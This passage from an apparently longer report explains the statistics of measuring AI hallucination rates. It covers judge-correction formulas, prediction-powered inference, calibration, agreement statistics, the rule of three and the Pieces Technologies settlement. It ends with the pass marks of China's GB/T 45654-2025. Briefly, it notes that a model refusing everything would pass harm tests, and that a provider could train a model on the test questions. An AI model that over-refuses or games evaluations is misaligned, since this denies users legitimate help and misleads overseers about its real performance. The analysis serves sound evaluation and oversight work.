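The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J, and it determines how much the correction magnifies an error in the flagged rate. At J = 0.85, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate, but at J = 0.1 it becomes 10 points. At J = 0, the judge flags the same share of answers whether or not they are hallucinated, and no formula can recover p. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Vectara's open detector had a balanced accuracy of 64% on RAGTruth and a J of about 0.29, so a one-point error would grow to about 3.5 points.

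### Corrected rates below zero

The corrected rate is negative if the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its assumed rate of false flags (q is below 1 − Sp). In the example, a specificity of 0.95 and a flagged rate of 4% give −1.2%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, which is standard, but a supplier should not then report that the system makes no errors. A negative result means that sampling error pushed the estimate below zero or that the specificity doesn't apply to these answers.

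Published data contain a case of this. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, studied medical answers that give a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information. This is overconfidence and not hallucination, but the arithmetic is the same. In a sample of 120 answers, the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 44% as unsafe, whereas a majority of the physicians found 6.7% unsafe. A separate sample gave the judge a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. Putting these into the formula gives

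(0.44 + 0.55 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.55 − 1) ≈ −0.02

so the "corrected" rate is −2%. The judge's specificity on the first sample was in fact about 0.60, and a difference of five points was enough to turn 6.7% into a negative number. The estimate of 0.55 had a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.67, and the perfect sensitivity rested on six unsafe answers, all of which the judge caught. Afrasyab accordingly treats the judge as a screen that shows the direction of a change but cannot measure an absolute rate.

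### Why a correction may not carry over to another model

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be measured once and reused for every system if the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. The counts in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* show that this condition can fail. Under the better instruction, GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 0.91 on Gemma's answers and 0.73 on Mistral's, although the questions were the same. It flagged 59% of Mistral's answers as hallucinated, while the human labeller had flagged 51%. A supplier that corrected the 59% using the values measured on Gemma would get 65%, which is further from the labeller's 51% than the uncorrected figure.

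*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case, from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

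A bank's supplier faces the same risk whenever it updates its assistant. If the new version writes longer answers or hedges more, the judge may flag more or fewer of them even if the share of false answers hasn't changed. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model, with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. That requires new human labels for each version, which removes much of the saving from using an automated judge.

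### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way to combine a few trusted labels with many automated ones. People grade a random sample of the system's own answers, and the judge labels both that sample and all the rest. In a refined version, PPI++, the estimate is

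human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose people find 10 hallucinations in 500 answers (2.0%), the judge flags 34 of the same 500 (6.8%), and it flags 6.7% of 10,000 others. The original method gives 2.0 + 6.7 − 6.8 = 1.9%. The judge's false flags largely cancel out, because they inflate both of its rates equally.

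Giving the judge full weight would make the estimate less precise than using the 500 human labels alone, with a standard error of about 1.0 point instead of 0.6. The best weight λ for the example judge is about 0.27, which lowers the standard error to about 0.55. This modest gain is equivalent to having roughly 650 human labels instead of 500. As a judge gets worse, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, so a poor judge reduces precision less than it does under the older correction.

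However, it relies on a different assumption, that the graded sample represents the answers to which the supplier applies the result. Lee and colleagues show that if the true error rate differs between the sample and those answers, prediction-powered inference is biased while the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A supplier that grades last year's answers and applies the result to this year's risks this bias. PPI++ also only partly corrected the biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the true lead of 4.8 points fell outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

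Fiedler asks anyone who reports results from a judge to state whether the results are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the same labels were used for several models, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval includes. An interval may include the chance variation from the choice of questions but leave out the uncertainty about the judge.

### Why a score of 0.92 is not a 92% probability

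Judges often return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. In *HalluScan* (2026), the faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that the judge considers supported. A score of 0.92 could mean that the judge considers 23 of 25 claims supported and two unsupported. It does not mean that the answer has a 92% chance of being right.

A score may not behave like a probability even if its makers call it one. *The Labeling Problem* also tested a program that estimates the probability that a reference text implies a given answer. With the natural cut-off of 0.5, below which an answer counted as hallucinated, the program flagged 155 of the 166 answers from Llama-3-8B that the person had found correct. Agreement with the person was highest at a cut-off of 0.01, and even then it was only modest. The program was estimating whether a short reference implied the whole answer,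 and a true answer with added detail rarely passes that test.

To test probability calibration, someone has to compare stated confidence with results. The usual procedure sorts scored answers into groups, such as those between 0.9 and 1.0, has people check them, and compares each group's average score with the share that was correct. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error:

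ECE = Σ (number in group / total) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose 600 answers have an average score of 0.95 and 510 of them (85%) are correct, while another 400 have an average score of 0.70 and 280 of them (70%) are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the average error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. All of this error comes from the most confident answers, which customers are least likely to double-check. The average can look small despite this, so a supplier should report the gap for each group as well.

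Calibration error can also differ between groups of people. Caban cites a study of AI agents that compared results with simulated and real users. The error was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a pooled figure would have described neither group well.

### Agreement between judges and people

Suppliers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a judge that never flags anything agrees 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

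κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that flags nothing, expected and observed agreement are both 98%, so kappa is 0. The example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, agrees with people less often (94.9% of the time) but has a kappa of about 0.40.

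Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. On a test set where half the answers are hallucinated, the same judge has a kappa of 0.85. Many validation sets are balanced like this, so a supplier could honestly report 0.85 for a judge whose kappa would be 0.40 on its customers' conversations.

In the extreme case, where every rating is the same, kappa is undefined. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) discloses such a case. Clinicians and automated judges agreed on hallucination in all 30 assessments, but every rating was a pass, so the formula divides zero by zero. This agreement is some evidence that the automated judges rarely raise false alarms, but no evidence that they would notice a hallucination.

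Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters and simple categories. Krippendorff's alpha handles more raters, missing ratings and graded scales. On a five-point scale, for example, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 0 when the two are equal and negative when raters disagree more than chance would produce. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or compliance, a convention based on Krippendorff's own advice.

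Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026, and found that 26 (47%) gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular failings, so the 47% is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 26 contain no ratings of their own, and some of the others use fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, so there is no second rater to compare. His broader finding, that about 80% of the papers omit or misuse such statistics, has weaker support. When three language models repeated his classification, the four estimates, including his, ranged from 61% to 84%, and their agreement was below the lowest threshold he proposes.

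Even high agreement would not make a score valid. Caban imagines a rule that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains the word "Paris". The rule would consistently accept the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

### Caban's multiplicative model

Caban also offers a model of how problems accumulate when a test uses generated tasks, simulated users and an automated judge. He gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that the whole can be no more valid than their product. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the result is

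0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

He calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. It assumes the three losses are independent. He could not calculate it for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because none had a usable figure for the judge.

The model usefully shows that three tolerable weaknesses can make a poor test, but the 0.42 should not appear in a compliance file. The three factors measure different things: how closely the tasks match the intended ones, how well simulated users reproduce results with real ones, and how far raters agree. It is unclear what their product is 42% of, and it can't be used to correct a reported rate of 1.5%. Errors in a rate also don't always compound. When the true rate is one third, the example judge's misses and false flags cancel exactly, so its reported rate is correct.

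### The limits of human labels

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, which is more reasonable for some tasks than others. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence to check against, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In *The Labeling Problem*, annotators sometimes had to look facts up. Their kappa was 0.81, and the main results are based on one person's labels. Caban reports a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbot responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203. No correction can help in that case, because the experts had no shared idea of what they were rating.

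Individual graders can also be careless. Afrasyab had to exclude one of three physicians from part of the study. That physician called 5.8% of the answers in one set unsafe and 87.8% in another, and gave nearly identical written reasons for 79 of 90 answers. The physician also marked no answers in the second set as cut off, while the other two marked 17 and 19.

Even small grading mistakes matter when hallucinations are rare. If human graders wrongly mark 1% of correct answers as hallucinated, they will report a rate of about 3% for a system whose true rate is 2%. A supplier that uses their labels to correct its automated judge will reproduce this overestimate.

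## How much testing a low error rate requires

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment and drafts doctors' progress notes. By 2024 it was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. People who grade answers by hand can easily be wrong in 1% of cases, a thousand times that limit, so it is hard to see what evidence could support the claim.

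### The settlement with Texas

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In a press release of 18 September 2024, his office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time.

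Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal, for *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. Most generated text lacks such a system too, but its absence made the rate harder for anyone else to check, because Pieces decided which errors were severe.

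The agreement lasts five years and imposes no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it is calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what its products are for, and their known risks and limitations. According to Healthcare Dive, the company must submit to compliance monitoring but can ask to be released after one year.

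None of these requirements sets a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate. Pieces could comply by disclosing a weak method, although a hospital with a statistician on staff might notice the weakness. The press release doesn't give a competing error rate, whereas the FTC could cite an independent test against Workado. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that officials had interviewed the company and received extensive documents on its classification system, evidence and calculations.

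The advertised rate had fallen a hundredfold in about a year. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. A bullet point at the top of the announcement gave the rate as "<.001". As a proportion, this is also 1 in 1,000, but a reader who took it for a percentage would think the rate was 100 times lower. Giving the number of errors found and the number of summaries checked would have avoided the ambiguity.

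Later enforcement has mostly involved other kinds of claims. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the recent cases involve claims made to businesses, like those made to the Texas hospitals. State attorneys general also continue to use general consumer law, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Unlike the Texas agreement, the FTC order against Workado requires the company to keep the evidence behind any accuracy claim. Each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088.

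Reviews of AI claims sometimes mention sample size. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, reviewed a monitor that was supposed to alert parents to laughing and crying. NAD found the evidence insufficient and mentioned a "limited sample size", according to *NAD Examines AI Claims*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. But the firm found it hard to tell exactly where the evidence fell short.

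### The rule of three

For an error rate, statistics does give a minimum. Suppose a hospital checks n summaries, and each has the same probability p of containing a severe hallucination, independently of the others. The probability that all n are free of severe hallucinations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, such a clean result would be unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

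(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Supporting a rate of severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 therefore requires checking about 300,000 summaries without finding one. If the check finds a single severe hallucination, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 474,000 summaries.

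| Claimed rate | Checks needed if no errors turn up | Checks needed if one turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.1% (Pieces in 2023) | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 0.001% (Pieces in 2024) | 300,000 | 474,000 |

A system can meet the claim and still fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300,000 checks without an error. A supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a system much better than its claim or a larger sample.

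Small tests with perfect results are common in medicine. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two had measured hallucinations or errors. One of these reported no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

Pieces had enough summaries for a test of 300,000. It had generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But checking 300,000 summaries would take a lot of clinicians' time. Clinical Trials Arena describes a study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 would take 460,000 hours, or roughly 250 years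 of full-time work for one person. A clinician looking only for severe errors would be faster, but even five minutes per summary would add up to 25,000 hours.

Doctors also read many of the summaries in the course of their work, but this counts as a check only if they compare the summary with the record. In the 2023 announcement, a hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made as support for the product. Some of the unedited summaries may have been correct, but others may have gone unedited because a busy doctor didn't make the comparison.

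### Screening by a second program

Pieces used a cheaper method. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random and has an "adversarial" AI compare them with the medical records and flag any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any errors.

The physician's review is essential at such low rates. If the screening program wrongly flagged 0.1% of good summaries, it would raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 summaries, compared with about 3 real errors at the advertised limit. Without the review, the reported rate would be about 100 times too high. Even with it, if physicians wrongly confirmed 1 in 100 of the false alarms, the count would double from about 3 errors to about 6.

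A more serious problem is that, in this description, nobody reads the summaries the program doesn't flag. If the program misses half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one, and finding none in 300,000 summaries supports only a rate below 1 in 50,000. Correcting for these misses requires measuring the program's sensitivity on a collection of real severe hallucinations. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 100 of them would take about 10 million summaries, nearly twice as many as Pieces had generated.

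Reading a random sample of the unflagged summaries would reveal missed errors, but it would save little work. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them contain a severe hallucination, people would again have to read about 300,000.

Planting errors takes much less work. If the company inserted severe errors into 300 summaries and the program flagged every one, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such errors below about 1%. But planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. A wrong dose typed in by an engineer contradicts the record outright, while a model may misread an ambiguous entry in a way that a second model would also accept. If the supplier explained how it chose the errors, a well-documented test of this kind would still be about the best support it could realistically offer for a rate this low.

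### Intervals for ordinary rates

Most suppliers claim error rates closer to 1% than 0.001%, and their tests usually find some errors. They then need a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* applies standard methods for calculating these intervals to language model tests. It treats the test questions as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions and recommends reporting a standard error with every score.

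The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works poorly when errors are few. For 3 errors in 200 answers, it runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, although a rate can't be negative. For no errors in 200, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 200 correct answers can't prove that the system never errs. In a 2025 position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

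The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a measured rate p̂ in n answers, its ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The term z²/(2n) moves the centre of the interval away from zero, because a low rate in a small sample is more likely to understate the true rate by a lot than to overstate it by as much.

| Errors | Answers | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
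|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| 150 | 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.3% to 1.8% |

The bank supplier's 1.5% from 200 answers is therefore compatible with one wrong answer in 200 and with more than one in 25.

A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same result here. The tester starts with a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each possible error rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 3 errors and 197 correct answers produce a 95% interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. This interval is easy to interpret because, given the prior, it contains the true rate with 95% probability. But the supplier chooses the prior. A prior equivalent to adding 98 imaginary correct answers to the test would narrow the interval to 0.4% to 2.9%, so the documentation has to state which prior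 the supplier used.

Readers also need to know what an interval describes. *CARE* (2026) tests a method for flagging hallucinations and omissions in medical summaries. On the smallest of its five datasets, with 37 test documents, the method failed its hallucination criterion 12.2% of the time, with a reported interval of 10.9% to 13.4%. A Wilson interval for 12.2% of 37 documents would run from about 5% to 26%. The reported interval is so narrow because it shows only how much the average changes when the researchers divide the same documents differently between calibration and testing. *CARE* states that its intervals are not population confidence intervals, but someone copying the figures into a compliance file could easily leave that warning out.

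### Several questions about one document

All of these formulas assume that errors are independent. This assumption often fails because many tests include several questions about each document. If a bank's assistant misreads a fee schedule, it may get every question about that schedule wrong. Miller recommends treating such questions as a cluster, and found that doing so more than tripled the standard errors on some popular tests.

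If each cluster contains m questions, and the errors within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the supplier's 200 questions come from 20 documents, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is then 3.7, so the 200 questions provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. With a sample size of 54, the Wilson interval around 1.5% widens to 0.2–9%.

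The study of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, or 191 of 12,999 sentences. If the sentences were independent, the standard error would be about 0.11 percentage points. But 54 of the 191 hallucinations came from one of the 18 experiments. Treating each experiment as a cluster of equal size raises the standard error to at least 0.35 points, even if the other 17 experiments all had the same number of errors.

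Pieces's summaries were clustered too, since the first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. A confusing entry in one patient's record could cause the same error day after day, and a clear record could produce 14 good summaries in a row. The safest approach is to check one summary per patient, but then 300,000 checks require 300,000 patients. Finding no errors in one summary from each of the 72,000 patients would support an error rate below about 1 in 24,000.

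### Repeated runs of the same test

The same model can also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Two assistants might each get 3 of 200 questions wrong in a test. The first fails on the same 3 questions every time, while the second has a 1.5% chance of failing on each question, so the questions it gets wrong vary from run to run.

Running the test ten times produces 2,000 answers from each assistant. For the second assistant, these are 2,000 independent answers, and the standard error falls from 0.86 to 0.27 percentage points. For the first, the nine extra runs add nothing about questions outside the test, and the standard error stays at 0.86. A supplier that reports "30 errors in 2,000 answers" for the first assistant has overstated its evidence tenfold. Treating the ten answers to each question as a cluster corrects this. Repetition is still useful because it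 shows which of the two cases applies, but only new questions can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, offer a more general way to separate these sources of variation. They use generalised linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

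where p is the chance that a given system answers a given question correctly, a is the system's overall ability and b reflects how easy the question is. The values of b are assumed to follow a bell curve. Fitting the model to results from several systems gives an estimate of each question's difficulty and shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions.

This helps avoid confusing different measures of performance, which Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes as a common fault. The first assistant fails the same 3 of the 200 questions every time, so its error rate on those questions is exactly 1.5%. Its rate on the wider pool of questions could be from about 0.5% to 4.3%. A regulator usually wants the rate on the wider pool, but a supplier that reports many runs may be giving the rate on the test questions.

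Evaluators should disclose the method's assumptions, such as the bell curve, because its results depend on them. The method is also less informative when error rates are very low. With only 3 errors in 200 answers, evaluators can learn little about which questions are hard, and a more elaborate model may mainly reflect its designers' assumptions.

### Test cases unlike real use

An interval applies only to the pool the questions came from. Customers may ask different questions, just as Workado's customers checked different kinds of text. If they do, the true error rate on their questions may lie far outside the interval, however large the sample.

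An advertising case from August 2026 shows that even a very large dataset may not support a claim. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes. *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, recounts how the company gave NAD an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years. NAD found the claim "proven to reduce falls" unsupported, because the studies showed only that falls were less common where the system was in use, and the company itself had warned in its report against inferring a cause. NAD accepted the narrower claim that falls dropped by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve".

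Self-driving cars are the best-known case of people comparing error counts collected under different conditions. Companies testing them on Californian public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ratio of the two does not rank companies by safety. Companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and reported in different ways. Their reports left out tests on private roads, in simulation and outside California. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

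Two equally good self-driving systems can have very different disengagement rates if they drive on different roads. Suppose each disengages once per 10,000 miles on motorways and once per 1,000 miles in cities. Over 100,000 miles, a company that drives 90% of its miles on motorways will report 19 disengagements, while one that drives 90% in cities will report 91, almost five times as many. A hallucination rate from live use has the same weakness. An assistant that mostly gives out opening hours will have a lower rate than an equally good one that mostly explains mortgages.

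Federal crash reports are even harder to compare, because they come without mileage, and a company that drives more will report more crashes. Lin and colleagues regard studies that relate crashes to miles driven as stronger evidence. One covered 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. But such studies depend on how researchers construct the human comparison, and on data that the operator holds and has an interest in. (Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the conditions a comparison requires.)

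The rule of three also applies to cars. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a self-driving system is no worse would take roughly 250 million miles without a death. Human drivers would be involved in an average of about 0.09 deaths over 7.14 million miles, so driving that far without a death would prove almost nothing. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

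### Updates after the test

An interval also applies only to the version that someone tested. A new model, a changed instruction or a different way of retrieving documents may alter the error rate, and the old sample can't show by how much. NIST researchers, in a March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems, accordingly see a growing need to monitor systems in real use, although they consider tests before release valuable. (The report appears in NIST's catalogue of publications.)

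Pieces changed its product often. In the 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer praised the team for revising and customising its AI in response to the hospital's feedback, and the company said it adapted the output to each customer. Its first million summaries therefore came from several versions of the software. If a company checks 150,000 summaries before an update and 150,000 after it, and finds no errors, only the second 150,000 are evidence about the current version, and they support an error rate below 1 in 50,000.

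Pieces generated about 4.4 million summaries between August 2023 and September 2024, or about 340,000 a month. If it had released an update every month, it would have had to check nearly every summary to support its advertised error rate for each version. Its earlier claim of less than 0.1% needs only 3,000 checks with no errors found, which a company could realistically repeat after every major update.

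## Combining scores and setting pass marks

However accurately an error rate is measured, somebody still has to decide what rate is good enough to approve a system. If the test covers several properties, somebody also has to decide how far a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. China has written its answers into a national standard, with exact percentages and sample sizes.

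### China's 90% pass mark

GB/T 45654-2025 sets safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it in full as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, not a compulsory one, but its introduction says that it supports the official filing process for services that could influence public opinion. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed that process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, but users can't see from these whether the model scored 90.1% or 99%.

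Section 5.2 requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Of these, 17 concern discrimination or content that the state prohibits, such as incitement to separatism. Another 12 concern commercial violations and the rights of individuals. The last two are content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge and content that doesn't help the user, and they apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information.

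Section 5.2 also has a separate paragraph on accuracy, but it gives no number. Providers must use "technical measures" to bring answers closer to what the user asked for and to common scientific knowledge, and to reduce errors. An assessor checks this by confirming in the technical documentation that such measures exist. A provider could therefore comply without knowing its hallucination rate. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires a declared accuracy figure, although it sets no minimum.

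Appendix B describes how to test a model's outputs. The standard labels it "for reference", so other methods may be acceptable.

| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Graded by | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, manual | 2,000 | 1,000 | People | At least 90% free of the risks |
| Safe content, technical | Same bank | 1,000 | Keywords, classifiers or similar | At least 90% free of the risks |
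| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | People | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | People | At most 5% refused |

A model has to pass all four. The last test is a sensible safeguard, because a model that refused everything would produce very little harmful content. Appendix B also requires monthly updates to the question banks, but it doesn't require graders to be independent of the provider or two people to grade the same answer. The regulator may demand more than these minimums. In July 2024, before the standard existed, the Wall Street Journal reported that the regulator wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*).

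The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can fail completely on some of them. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks about prohibited content and discrimination. If a bank of 2,000 has exactly 50 each on age, gender and health discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 75 of these questions. A model that gave a discriminatory answer to all 75 could still pass with 92.5%. The minimum for gross inaccuracy is only 20 questions, or about ten in the sample, so a model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point.

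Section 5.1 suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. The standard gives this bank a different name from the one in Appendix B but doesn't require the two to contain different questions, so a provider could train its model on the test questions. CSET also doubts how far the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

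### The chance of passing

If a share f of a model's answers contains a listed risk, and the questions are an independent random sample, the chance of passing one test of 1,000 is the chance of at most 100 bad answers:

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 100

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 1,000. The table gives the result for several true rates. The third column assumes that people and software grade equally well and that their samples are independent. The fourth is for a single test with a stricter pass mark.

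| True share of acceptable answers | Passes one test at 90% | Passes both tests at 90% | Passes one test at 91.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A model with a true rate of 89% falls short of the requirement but passes a single test about one time in six. Requiring it to pass two tests reduces that chance to about 3%, or somewhat more if the samples share questions, as they probably would with a bank of only 2,000. The second test also makes it harder for good models to pass. A model exactly at the limit on all four of the standard's measures just complies, but would pass on all four only about 9% of the time.

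The refusal tests are less precise because they have only 300 questions each. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse, one point below the pass mark, passes that test about 28% of the time. Clusters of related questions reduce precision further. If the 1,000 questions gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the 89% model would pass a single test nearly a third of the time.

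Grading errors can change the result in either direction. Suppose the software catches 90% of unacceptable answers and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. A model whose answers are acceptable 95% of the time would score 90.75% on average and fail about one time in five. If the software were instead a keyword filter that catches 30% of unacceptable answers and raises no false alarms, a model whose answers are acceptable only 70% of the time would score about 91%. That model would fail the manual test, which is a good reason to require both tests.

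A provider can also retest until it passes. If it draws a fresh sample each time, then within five attempts the 89% model has a 60% chance of passing a single test and a 13% chance of passing both tests in the same attempt. Appendix B doesn't limit the number of attempts. Retesting can be legitimate if the rules are fixed beforehand. For example, the international standard *Statistical methods — Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (iTeh Standards) includes a two-stage procedure to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. An official therefore needs to know how many tests the provider ran, including the ones it failed.

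### Choosing between two wrong verdicts

Any pass mark can approve a system that should have failed or reject one that should have passed. In metrology, the probability of wrongly accepting an item is the *consumer's risk*, and the probability of wrongly rejecting one is the *producer's risk*. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to balance the two risks. It separates the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value and calls the gap between them a *guard band*.

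With a sample of 1,000, a regulator that wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model below 90% could require a measured 91.6%, a guard band of 1.6 points (last column of the table). The 89% model would almost never pass, but a model with a true rate of 92% would fail 30% of the time instead of 1%. A regulator more concerned about rejecting good products could accept a measured score slightly below 90%.

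The guide treats both limits as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences of error. If a system gives dosing advice, for example, wrongly approving it could injure patients, while wrongly rejecting it might only delay a useful product. For an assistant that suggests recipes, a regulator could reasonably accept a higher consumer's risk. Either way, the regulator should write down its decision rule before the test so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

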